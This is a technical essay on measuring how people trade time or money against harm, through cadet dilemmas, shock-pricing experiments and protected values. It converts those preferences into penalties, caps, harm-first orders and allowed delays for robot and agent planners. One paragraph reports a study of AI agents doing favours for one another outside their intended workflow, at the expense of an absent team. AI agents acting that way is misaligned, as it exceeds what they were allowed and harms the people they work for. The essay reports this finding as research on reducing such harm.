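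Each cadet answered three times, first without advice. The adviser then recommended in writing that the cadet minimize total deaths, and the cadet answered again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimizing civilian deaths, and the cadet answered a third time.

At first, 61 per cent of the cadets chose one of the three intermediate options. Tossell and colleagues treat this as a replication of the earlier result, but the 64 per cent in the original experiment is the share of participants who compromised at least once in 21 answers. Those participants chose an intermediate option a little under 60 per cent of the time, so compromises made up only about 37 per cent of all answers where one was available. The cadets compromised more readily, perhaps because three of their five options were compromises, while some of the original scenarios had only one.

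After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the median answer moved from option 2, which sacrifices most of the soldiers, to the balanced option 3. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer. Overall, 19 cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first one, and only one finished with an answer that protected them less.

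Cadets advised by the robot changed 49 per cent of their answers, and those advised by the human changed 48 per cent. Because the groups were small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 26 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a substantial gap. All the cadets also received the advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. The final move towards civilians could therefore reflect the cadets' own values, the position of this advice at the end, or a wish to follow the adviser's latest recommendation.

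The graded options recorded changes by cadets who might have seemed to refuse any trade in a two-option dilemma. One cadet moved towards fewer total deaths but didn't think it ethical for all the dead to be civilians. Another took the "next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Others did refuse to trade, often saying that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't, the same distinction that changed the answers in the original experiment.

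The cadets' explanations changed along with their choices. In the robot group, the share who justified their answer by total deaths or the mission's success fell from 49 per cent after the first recommendation to 22 per cent after the second. The share who cited a duty to protect civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent.

Because the cadets saw only one set of numbers, we can't tell from their answers whether they gave harm a weight or set a cap on it. But their readiness to change their answers suggests a practical problem with measuring λ by asking people. If a household robot recommends the quicker route and then asks its owner how much dirt on the rug is acceptable, the recommendation may change the owner's answer.

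## Payment for another person's pain, and refusals at any price

In the war dilemmas, people gave up some lives to save others, but someone who lets a robot cause damage usually gains only time or money, and somebody else may suffer the damage. Psychologists have studied this kind of bargain in two ways, and the results seem hard to reconcile. People who could earn money by giving a stranger real electric shocks wanted about 50p a shock on average. But when people answered general questions about harms such as felling an old forest or dumping waste in a river, they said more than half the time that no benefit could ever be great enough to justify the harm.

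### The price of a shock

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, randomly paired 160 adults as a decider and a receiver, who didn't know each other's identity. The researchers first gave everyone a few shocks to find an intensity that was mildly painful for that person. The deciders then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices between sums of up to £20 that came with up to 20 shocks. Half of the choices involved shocks to the decider and half involved shocks to the receiver, but the decider always kept the money. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices. The deciders knew that their choices would stay secret.

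In an example from Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, a decider can have £10 with 7 shocks or £15 with 10 shocks. The three extra shocks bring in £5, or £1.67 each. These were the average prices:

| Who gets the shock | Paid to prevent one shock | Required to add one shock |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 20p | 30p |
| A stranger | 40p | 50p |

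A decider who put the average price on a stranger's pain would therefore take the £15. People gave up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves, which Crockett and colleagues call hyperaltruism. They were less generous when the researchers invited them to give some of their winnings to charity, donating an average of 20 per cent.

### From harm aversion to a penalty weight

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, repeated the task with 175 people to test the effects of two drugs. Their model values an option that brings $\Delta m$ more pounds and $\Delta s$ more shocks at

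$$V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s,$$

if we leave out loss aversion for now. The harm aversion parameter $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1, and each person has one value for their own pain and another for a stranger's. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0 accepts any number of shocks for any profit, while someone with a $\kappa$ close to 1 wants a huge sum for a single shock. The two options are equally good when $V = 0$, so the price of a shock is

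$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta m}{\Delta s} = \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

This is a penalty weight in pounds per shock. We divide it by the value of a minute to convert it into minutes. The table shows the results for people who took a placebo and people who took citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts serotonin, assuming a minute is worth 25p. We calculated the values of $\kappa$ from the published prices.

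| Group and recipient | Price per shock | $\kappa$ | Minutes per shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, self | 35p | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| Placebo, stranger | 44p | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| Citalopram, self | 60p | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Citalopram, stranger | 73p | 0.42 | 2.9 |

The size of $\kappa$ depends on the unit of money. If we counted in pence, the same 44p would give a $\kappa$ of 0.98, so a designer should convert $\kappa$ into a price before using it. The price can also change. One dose of citalopram raised the price of a stranger's pain by two thirds without changing how much pain people could bear.

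The full model also gives losses $L$ times the weight of gains, so a person requires $L\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ to add a shock but pays only $\kappa/((1-\kappa)L)$ to prevent one. The average prices of 50p and 40p for a stranger in the 2014 experiment would correspond to an $L$ of about 1.12 and a central price of 45p. The same effect could make an owner's λ depend on a robot's factory settings. The owner has to accept extra damage to speed up a robot that starts in a careful mode, but has to give up time to reduce the damage from one that starts in a fast mode. If the two values of λ differed by the same ratio as the prices for a stranger's pain, λ would be a quarter higher when the robot starts in the careful mode.

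Apart from loss aversion, the model assumes a constant price per shock for each recipient. It correctly predicted 84 to 85 per cent of choices in the 2015 experiments, where guessing would get half right. Each person faced many combinations of gain and harm, so this is much better evidence that people weigh the two than a single question could provide. This accuracy doesn't rule out a minority who refuse at any price, because the model fits them too, with a $\kappa$ close to 1. The most anyone could earn from one extra shock was £20, so values of $\kappa$ above about 0.95 all predict refusal every time.

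Averages can hide such people. Suppose nine people have a $\kappa$ of 0.25, so they want 33p a shock, and a tenth refuses every sum and has a $\kappa$ of 1. The average $\kappa$ is 0.325, which converts to 48p, but the average price is infinite. A designer who used 48p would set the price a little too high for nine people and far too low for the tenth.

### Replications and imagined shocks

In both placebo groups of the 2015 study, people again put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own. But the groups had only 46 and 43 people, and the evidence in each was modest (p = 0.043 and 0.023). The average difference was about 10 pence, half the 2014 figure, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

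An independent group found an effect in the same direction with a different task. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) asked 63 people to accept or reject offers that combined money with a shock, and carried out some of the offers for real. People accepted fewer offers when they would get the money and a stranger would get the shock than when they would get both. They accepted the fewest when they would get the shock and a stranger would get the money. The owner of a self-driving car might likewise object to splashing pedestrians and still refuse a bumpier ride that would get other people home sooner.

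In *Modeling Morality in 3‑D*, Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) discuss two explanations for the higher price of a stranger's pain. People may find the stranger's pain worse, or they may value money less when they get it by hurting someone. Brain scans supported the second explanation: in more hyperaltruistic people, a region involved in valuing rewards responded less to money earned from a stranger's pain. But in the experiment by Volz and colleagues, when a stranger got both the shock and the money, people accepted about as few offers as when they got the money themselves (p = 0.06 for the difference), although they had no profit to feel guilty about. If guilt lowers the value of the money, and owners feel less guilty about harm that a robot causes, they may accept a lower price for that harm than for giving the shocks themselves.

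People also avoid shocking a stranger more than themselves when the shocks are only imagined. In an online study, *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants chose the option with fewer shocks and less money 46 per cent of the time for a stranger and 37 per cent for themselves. However, in *What we say and what we do*, people hurt others for money more often when the consequences were real. Imagined choices may therefore show which harms people mind more, but not how much money they would actually accept for each.

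### Harms that people say have no price

The second line of research concerns protected values. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, argue that these values come from rules about actions, and that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. For example, people who hold a protected value for forests say that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any trees. A penalty based on damage would not capture this objection, or the objection to a robot priest, because neither depends on damage.

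Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, describe sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. In one experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director who faced one of these two kinds of choice. They found that taboo trade-offs provoked moral outrage. Their theory predicts that people will be angrier the longer a decision-maker considers such a trade, even if he or she finally rejects it.

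If even considering a trade looks bad, a survey that asks people for a price may measure how much they want to avoid looking like someone who would name one. Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people who are asked how much money their children are worth find the question itself offensive. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that people who say they value something infinitely may make choices that contradict this.

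### Counterexamples

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) ran seven experiments to test whether people who say an action is never acceptable hold to that. In the first, 50 students considered 13 actions and said whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They answered "never" 57 per cent of the time, ranging from 28 per cent for eating tuna caught by boats that kill dolphins to 90 per cent for a company dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. The students could do so for about half of those actions, but withdrew only about 10 per cent of their "never" answers.

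A later experiment with 63 people included questions such as whether to open a dam that threatens 20 species of fish, if opening it would wipe out 2 other species. In the groups that looked for counterexamples to only half of their answers, the share of absolutes fell from 48 to 34 per cent in that half and hardly changed in the other, so answering twice does not by itself explain the fall.

People tried to find exceptions to 51 absolute answers and found one for 33. In 20 of these exceptions, the benefit was more of the thing they were protecting, such as saving many species by sacrificing a few. Only nine named a different kind of benefit, and four were vague. Someone who would sacrifice one species to save ten hasn't agreed to sacrifice one for money. The benefit of completing an agent's task is usually different in kind from whatever the agent harms, so most of these exceptions don't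 show that its owner would make the trade.

People also kept 16 absolutes after writing down an exception to each, so they can't have meant "no matter how great the benefits" literally. They may have been stating a rule they wanted to uphold, or showing how strongly they felt.

Baron and Leshner sum up protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". This overstates the results of the counterexample experiments, because participants kept 34 of the 51 absolutes. It fits the answers about risk somewhat better.

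### Very small risks

A person who gives a harm infinite weight should refuse even a tiny chance of it. To test this, Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the benefits ranged from cheaper wheat in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. Participants rated each harm-benefit pair at 16 combinations of probabilities. They also said whether the wheat would be acceptable if the chance of harm was low enough, only if there was no harm, or not even then. The researchers counted the second answer and the rarer third answer as protected values.

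This is how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain:

| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

In 43 per cent of the cases where people had stated an absolute, they accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of the harm. They also stated absolutes less often when the benefit was larger, in 19 per cent of cases when it was less malnutrition, compared with 30 per cent when it was cheaper American wheat. If they had put avoiding harm strictly first, the size of the benefit would have made no difference.

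Part of the decline down the table may come from the questionnaire. It showed all 16 combinations on one screen and made people redo their answers if they rated a worse combination more highly, so even careless ratings would tend to fall as the risk rose. But the rule did not force anyone to approve the wheat, and people often refused even the most favourable combination.

Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs with small harms and extrapolating to large ones. This would get round the £20 limit in the shock experiments, since accepting a one-in-ten-million chance of harm for £20 implies a price of at most £200 million for the harm itself. But their own results show that this calculation is unreliable, because the price would depend heavily on which probabilities the researcher chose. Anyone who weighs benefits and harms by their probabilities, and approves a guaranteed benefit with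 a one-in-100,000 risk of harm, should also approve a 10 per cent chance of the benefit with a one-in-ten-million risk. The benefit is a tenth as likely, but the harm is a hundredth as likely. Yet people who had stated absolutes approved the first offer in 28.2 per cent of cases and the second in only 13.4 per cent. People without absolutes approved them in 72.4 and 49.0 per cent of cases.

Some people may also treat a one-in-ten-million risk as zero. They would accept it for one robot but might not accept it for a whole product line, because ten million cleaning runs at that risk would cause about one accident. Baron and Leshner make the same point about policies, which turn a probability into a frequency when officials apply them repeatedly.

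In their last experiment, they varied the probability of harm and its amount, from one occurrence to 125. The amount affected people's answers about as much for protected values as for others, although people claim that it doesn't matter for protected values. People accepted harms to their protected values 36 per cent of the time when they rated the risks first, and 18 per cent when they first said what they considered absolute. A survey that begins by asking owners what a robot must never do may therefore find them less willing to accept risk in later questions.

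### Two ways of asking about a dam

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, directly tested the effect of question wording. They gave 74 students three dilemmas, including the dam and the 20 threatened species. Half the students said whether they would open the dam if it meant losing 2 species, then named the largest number they would sacrifice. The other half answered yes or no for losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

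Students with more protected values would sacrifice fewer species under the first method (a correlation of −0.57) but more under the second (0.38). The second correlation is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.63, but the two correlations differ by more than four standard errors. Bartels and Medin suggest that the first method draws attention to whether to cause any extinctions at all, while a list of five losses implies that some trade is appropriate and draws attention to the net benefit.

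Bartels and Medin describe the people who would sacrifice more species as more sensitive to quantity. This label is a little misleading, because a student who accepts all five losses never changes their answer. That student may be minimising extinctions, or may just think that one should act. Baron raised a similar objection, which Bartels and Medin acknowledge. A researcher who used only the first method would conclude that people with protected values care less about consequences, while one who used only the second would conclude that they care more.

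Bartels (2008) found a related effect when people judged decisions to harm. When they judged one decision alone, their moral rules affected whether they approved. When they compared two options, the total harm mattered, but not whether someone caused it or allowed it. Surveys about agents could produce the same split. Respondents might apply a moral rule when asked whether a robot may injure a pet, but compare outcomes when shown two robots with different speeds and accident rates.

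More recent work looks at cues that make a choice seem like a moral matter or an ordinary one. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which some instructions reminded people that "to err is human" and others stressed the moral context. In the paper's own eye-tracking research, the effect of such cues on ethical choices depended on whether the information appeared high or low on the screen. This interaction is hard to turn into a correction for λ, but it is another reason to test several layouts of a survey before trusting its answers.

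People with protected values can be harder to sway with wording than others. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) described environmental outcomes in either positive or negative terms. The wording changed the choices of people with few protected values, but not of people with strong ones.

### What a refusal could mean

Differences between the harms explain some of the gap between 50p and "never". The shocks were mild and brief, and the receivers had volunteered for the experiment. In the war dilemma, people objected much less when those at risk had accepted the risk. Deciders also can't avoid causing pain when they choose between, say, 7 and 10 shocks, but people answering the protected-value questions can refuse completely and give up nothing by doing so.

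When a person refuses an offer at any price, they may be giving the avoidance of harm strict priority over any gain, or they may have a very high price and dislike the question. They may also be following a rule against causing the harm themselves, even when causing it would reduce the total harm. Three questions would help distinguish these explanations. The first openly asks the person to accept a tiny chance of the harm in return for a large gain. The second presents the same gain and risk as an ordinary choice between two machine settings, with the accident rate in the description. The third asks whether the person would cause one such harm to prevent ten others.

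| Reason for the refusal | Tiny risk, asked openly | Tiny risk, as a setting | One harm to prevent ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm strictly first | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Rule against causing the harm | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Very high price | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| High price and a dislike of the question | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

Nobody appears to have put all three questions to the same people, but there is some evidence on each. The wheat experiment resembles the first question, and the 43 per cent who accepted the smallest risk don't fit either of the first two rows. On the second question, Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic, which fits the last row. On the third, many of the counterexamples people gave to their own absolutes were trades of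 this kind. When Baron and Leshner set two protected values against each other, people thought in 66 per cent of cases that sacrificing either one would not be immoral.

These findings suggest that a large minority of the refusals people call absolute, perhaps around half, would give way to a large enough offer. The rest could reflect real priorities, rules about actions, or a threshold higher than any study has offered. Tanner and Medin's result doesn't settle which, because describing an outcome positively or negatively is a much milder change than presenting a taboo trade as an ordinary one.

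Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a fast mode that saves 20 minutes but has a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring the owner's cat. An owner who weighs the risk by its probability and chooses the fast mode has a λ of at most 200 million minutes per injury, or about 380 years. If the owner refuses, λ may be higher, or the owner may put the cat strictly first. To check whether owners who chose the fast mode treated the risk as zero, a researcher could tell them that ten million households will use it every day and that about one cat a day will be hurt. Owners who weighed the risk by its probability have no reason to change their answer, because the time saved grows along with the number of injuries, but owners who treated the risk as zero might change theirs.

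## Turning measured preferences into a penalty, a cap or an allowed delay

After a study measures how an owner trades time against damage, the designer still has to turn that preference into an objective for the robot. An owner who weighs time against damage needs a penalty weight, one who sets a limit on damage needs a constraint, and one who allows a few extra minutes to avoid damage needs a planner that stays within that delay. If the designer chooses the wrong form, more accurate numbers can't always correct the error.

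### Putting λ into the agent's own units

For an owner who weighs delay against damage, the penalty weight λ should equal the rate at which they trade one for the other. If they would wait up to two minutes to spare one rug tile, λ is 2. The designer can use that number directly only if the robot's objective counts minutes and tiles, and many don't. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, measure how much the agent has reduced the set of states it can still reach, and subtract this penalty from a task reward in points.

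Suppose each minute of delay costs the robot $\rho$ points, and each dirty tile raises its side-effect measure $d$ by $k$. A dirty tile should cost as much as λ minutes of delay, so the weight β on $d$ has to satisfy

$$\beta k = \lambda\rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda\rho}{k}.$$

With λ = 2, a loss of 0.1 points per minute and a rise of 0.05 per tile, β is 4. The designer also has to check how often the penalty applies. If it applies at every step while a tile stays dirty, and the tile stays dirty for 20 steps, the total penalty for that tile is 20 times as large, so β should be 0.2.

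One β is enough only if ranking harms by $d$ matches how people rank them. Suppose breaking a vase also raises $d$ by 0.05, but the owner would wait an hour to save the vase. The penalty would then need a β of 120 for the vase and 4 for the tile, so the designer has to change the measure, for instance by counting each kind of damage separately with its own exchange rate. A simple check is to show people pairs of outcomes with the same $d$ and ask whether the two are equally bad.

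Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the units and scale of everything else in the objective. A value that works on one task may therefore fail on another. An exchange rate in minutes per tile is more likely to carry over, but the designer must redo the conversion for each agent.

Researchers often use round numbers instead of measured preferences. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) assumes that domain experts and ethicists will set the penalties, and illustrates this with a scale from 1 to 3. If the agent adds up the points, three of the mildest breaches count as much as one of the most serious. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) use a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect, such as breaking a vase on a carpet,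 and 10 for a severe one, such as breaking a vase on a hard floor. These numbers are fine for testing an algorithm, but nobody has shown that owners would accept two vases broken on the carpet to save one on the hard floor.

The way people report damage can also distort the penalty. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues tested, a person approves or disapproves each action, and the robot gives every disapproved action the largest penalty in the problem. If mild damage should cost 5 and severe damage 10, the robot penalizes both at 10. Even if the designer multiplies this penalty by a carefully measured λ, the robot will weigh mild damage twice as heavily as the owner wants.

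Raising λ is also a poor way to fix an agent that doesn't know which of its actions do harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that did favours for one another outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed as traps, a penalty on harmful favours cut the share that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Telling the agents exactly which code had broken later tests worked better, reducing harm to 20.7 per cent and raising the favour rate to 87 per cent. Because the agents could still do more while harming less, they did not yet face a trade-off, and a designer should look for improvements of this kind before asking people what they would give up.

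### Routes that no weight selects

In the box-and-rug example, once route B takes 28 minutes, no weight λ makes the robot choose it, because B beats A only if λ is above 4.5 and beats C only if λ is below 1. An owner with a cap of 3 dirty tiles still wants B. If the designer had fitted λ = 2 to this owner's original choice, the robot would now take A and dirty 6 tiles.

If the three routes are plotted with tiles along the bottom and minutes up the side, the straight line from A to C shows what the robot achieves on average by alternating between them. Taking A one time in three and C otherwise dirties 2 tiles and takes 23.3 minutes per run on average. B also dirties 2 tiles but takes 28 minutes, so it lies above the line. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling drones, proves that no linear weight selects such an option, because for every weight some other option scores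 better.

The same thing can happen with a smooth range of choices. Ramirez and colleagues consider a setting $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with task cost $\cos x$ and harm $\sin x$. Raising $x$ improves the task and increases the harm, and a cap on harm selects a setting in between. But minimising

$$\cos x + c\sin x$$

selects the most harmful setting whenever $c$ is below 1 and the harmless one whenever $c$ is above 1. A designer who adjusts $c$ sees the agent jump from one extreme to the other and never finds the compromise.

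Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted objectives on a simulated submarine that can fetch a small treasure nearby or a larger one further away. The trade-off between treasure value and travel time has the same awkward shape. After training the submarine with 11 different weightings, they concluded that weighted objectives favour certain regions of the trade-off and that weights covering the rest are hard to find.

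An owner with a constant exchange rate prefers A or C to a 28-minute B, so the robot is right to ignore B. Papers on these methods usually treat this as a defect of weights, but it is one only when the owner has a cap. The designer therefore needs to know the form of the preference as well as its size.

A designer can also penalize only the damage above the cap. If the penalty adds $c$ minutes for each tile beyond the third, A counts as $10 + 3c$ minutes, while B and C count as 28 and 30. The robot then chooses B whenever $c$ is above 6. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. The limit is still soft, because a long enough delay can outweigh the penalty. If B and C both took an hour, $c$ would have to be above 16.7 to stop the robot from choosing A.

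### A weight that rises until the cap holds

When a robot has three routes, it can cross out those that exceed the cap and take the fastest of the rest. An agent that chooses among millions of sequences of actions can't list them all. Engineers then often use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts. After each run, it applies the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(H - h)\big),$$

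where $H$ is the harm in that run, $h$ is the cap and $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises when the robot exceeds the cap, as *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, and falls when the robot has room to spare.

With a cap of 3 tiles and λ starting at zero, the robot first takes A and dirties 6 tiles, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, B scores better than A, so the robot takes B and λ starts to fall again. The robot ends up switching between A and B. The table shows where λ settles in the three versions of the room.

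| Room | λ settles near | Routes taken | Average minutes | Average tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | A on a quarter of runs, B on the rest | 13 | 3 |
| B takes 28 minutes | 3.3 | A and C equally often | 20 | 3 |
| A dirties 3 tiles | 0 | A every time | 10 | 3 |

One cap therefore corresponds to three different weights. The multiplier is the time that allowing one more tile on average would save in a given room, which is one minute in the original room and 3.3 minutes in the second. If an owner has a cap, a λ measured in one room depends on that room as much as on the owner.

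The second row also shows the risk of this procedure, which enforces the cap only on average. The robot never takes B, and it dirties 6 tiles on half its runs. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves for its own problem that the best policy under an average cap can be a random mixture of two fixed policies. Freezing λ at its final value doesn't help, because A and C score the same at 3.3 minutes per tile and the robot has no reason to divide its runs equally between them. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) warns generally against treating a capped problem as an ordinary weighted one, even with the best multiplier.

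This robot would not satisfy an owner who said "never more than three tiles." To enforce the cap on every run, the designer can make the robot count the tiles it dirties and rule out any step that would exceed the limit. For rare accidents, a cap on probability makes more sense than a count. In one experiment in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), a simulated vehicle first learns to reach its target as safely as it can, and the procedure then adjusts λ until the chance of a safe run is close to a chosen level.

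Ramirez and colleagues compared the two methods on a classification task with a required level of 70 per cent for one of the outputs. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, met the target. The adjusting multiplier met it for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked, but each attempt takes another training run, and a search of this kind took seven runs in a second task. On the cosine example, however, the multiplier's simple update never settles and needs damping to reach the compromise. An agent that meets a cap in training may also exceed it in a new home.

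I think their argument about accountability is at least as important as the one about tuning. Anyone can check whether an agent stays within a limit of three tiles, and raising the limit to five is a visible decision. A developer who lowers λ from 2 to 1 may relax the limit just as much, but the change looks like routine tuning. They advise using penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. The designer still has to find out which is which, and people's own statements are an unreliable guide, since people will accept many of the harms they call unconditionally unacceptable if they get enough in return.

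### Putting harm first

In the original room, any λ above 8 sends the robot round the rug on route C, as harm-first priority would. But a high weight matches that priority only while C is short enough. With λ = 9, B's total, including the harm penalty, is 32, so the robot switches to B once C takes longer than 32 minutes. If someone leaves a chair in the way and C takes 40 minutes, the robot goes over the rug. With λ = 1,000, it still does so once C takes more than about 34 hours.

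A high enough weight always exists if the designer knows the longest possible delay and the smallest possible difference in harm. With risks, that difference can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is high enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the preference as an axiom called Safety First, under which a plan with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every plan with none. The paper shows that someone who holds to this axiom, and is otherwise consistent, compares plans first by the probability of staying safe and considers other rewards only when those probabilities are equal.

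The Safety First axiom conflicts with the usual assumption of continuity. Suppose an owner prefers a quick safe run to a slow safe run, and prefers both to an injured cat. Continuity requires some chance of injury at which the owner finds the quick run exactly as good as the slow safe one. That chance would give the owner's exchange rate between time and injury risk, but under Safety First no such chance exists.

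Taken literally, the harm-first rule produces odd behaviour. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes with a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring the cat, and another takes 10 hours with nine-tenths of that chance. A harm-first robot takes the 10-hour route. A robot that treats an injury as equivalent to 200 million minutes of delay would accept only about one extra second for the lower risk, so it takes the 10-minute route.

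If every movement carries some risk, the safest plan for a robot may be to stay on its charger. Similarly, *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with penalties, found that task success fell to zero in every run when it trained on the penalty alone. A harm-first robot still has the task as a second aim, but that aim only decides between equally safe plans, which are rare when there are small risks everywhere.

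The usual fix is to treat nearly equal risks as equal. Skalse and colleagues build a small tolerance into their learning methods. For one family of methods, their proof of strict priority holds only if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which a designer generally can't know beforehand. A household robot would need a larger tolerance, chosen so that the robot ignores differences in risk that its owner would ignore.

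Harm-first priority, unlike a cap, still gives the robot a route when every route does some harm. If the rug covers the whole floor, a cap of zero rules out every route, while a harm-first robot takes the one with the fewest tiles. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that a priority order doesn't require anyone to know in advance how safe the agent can be. Shakerinava and colleagues add that the best plan under a strict priority order never needs to be random, unlike the best plan under a cap on average harm.

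They also concede that such orders fit only aims that people refuse to trade off, and that these may be less common in practice. The wheat experiment supports this, because people often approved a tiny chance of harms that they had called unacceptable at any level of risk. A very large weight describes those answers better than a strict order does, and it still allows the robot to act when there is a tiny risk of harm.

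### Putting the task first, with an allowed delay

The planner of Saisubramanian and colleagues uses the opposite assumption, that the robot has no information about the rug, and works in three steps.

1. The robot collects information about damage. A person can answer questions about particular actions, correct the robot as it works or demonstrate the job, or the robot can try things out in a simulator.
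2. It fits a statistical model to these reports, so that it can predict the penalty for actions nobody has commented on.
3. It plans again. Among the plans that cost no more than the slack δ above the best achievable, it picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

The robot can also calculate the smallest slack that avoids all damage. It first solves the task while ignoring the rug, which gives a time of 10 minutes. It then disables every action that dirties a tile and solves the task again, which gives 30 minutes. The smallest slack is the difference, 20 minutes. If no route remains with those actions disabled, some damage is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

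Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the planner on simulated box-pushing and driving problems, using 15-by-15 grids. Where damage was avoidable, the minimum slack was typically within 15 per cent of the task's cost. As they raised the slack from 40 to 100 per cent of that minimum, damage tended to fall and the task's cost barely changed. The robot needed the fewest samples when it learned from corrections. Demonstrations didn't always reduce damage, because they contained no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

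These were easy cases for an owner. In the invented room, the robot has to take three times as long to keep the rug clean, and we can't learn from the simulations whether anyone would want that.

They prefer an allowed delay to a weight because people can understand and control it more easily than an abstract coefficient. Keeping the penalty separate also prevents mistakes about damage from corrupting the robot's model of its task. Finally, an allowed delay limits how late the task can finish, which a weight does not. I find the last reason the most convincing, because a robot with a high penalty weight (λ) might spend hours avoiding a rug.

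Their experimental comparison with a weight is less persuasive. They adapted the method of Krakovna and colleagues, tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8. The weighted planner did badly with a learned model of the damage but much better with a perfect one, sometimes nearly as well as an agent that knew everything about the side effects. Much of its poor performance therefore seems to have come from errors in the model. They also didn't set the weight from an owner's choices, so the comparison doesn't test a calibrated λ.

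Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a planner will use all of its slack for a trivial improvement. A weight doesn't have this flaw. Given 20 minutes of slack, the robot chooses C over B and takes 16 extra minutes to spare the last two tiles. An owner with λ = 2 would think a four-minute delay was enough. The robot could avoid this by showing the owner all three options for the room: 6 tiles with no delay, 2 tiles with a delay of 4 minutes, or none with a delay of 20 minutes.

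The planner may also use less slack than the owner allows. To keep the total loss within δ, it limits the loss at each decision to $(1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor on future rewards. With the value of 0.95 used in their experiments, a slack of 20 minutes lets any single decision lose at most one minute. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, say that slacks with this guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They also distinguish slack ("at most 20% slower") from an absolute threshold ("in 30 minutes"). A percentage allows a long delay on a long job, while a 30-minute deadline allows no delay if the job already takes that long.

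Ranking the task first is a poor fit for grave harm because the slack, or allowed delay, doesn't grow with the danger. Suppose someone is asleep on the floor, the slack is 5 minutes, and going around them adds 6 minutes. Every plan within the slack passes too close to the person, and the planner picks the least bad of those. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the method for milder side effects. Another approach they describe is more suitable for graver harm. The robot plans as though it may not alter anything it is unsure about, asks a person for permission if that leaves no plan, and stops if it can't avoid the damage.

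### An order that depends on the place

A single order of priorities for every situation is crude. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the order change with the context. Its simulated underwater robot prioritizes collecting samples in open water and avoiding damage when it carries a sample near coral. A warehouse robot prioritizes fast delivery until it enters a narrow corridor where people work.

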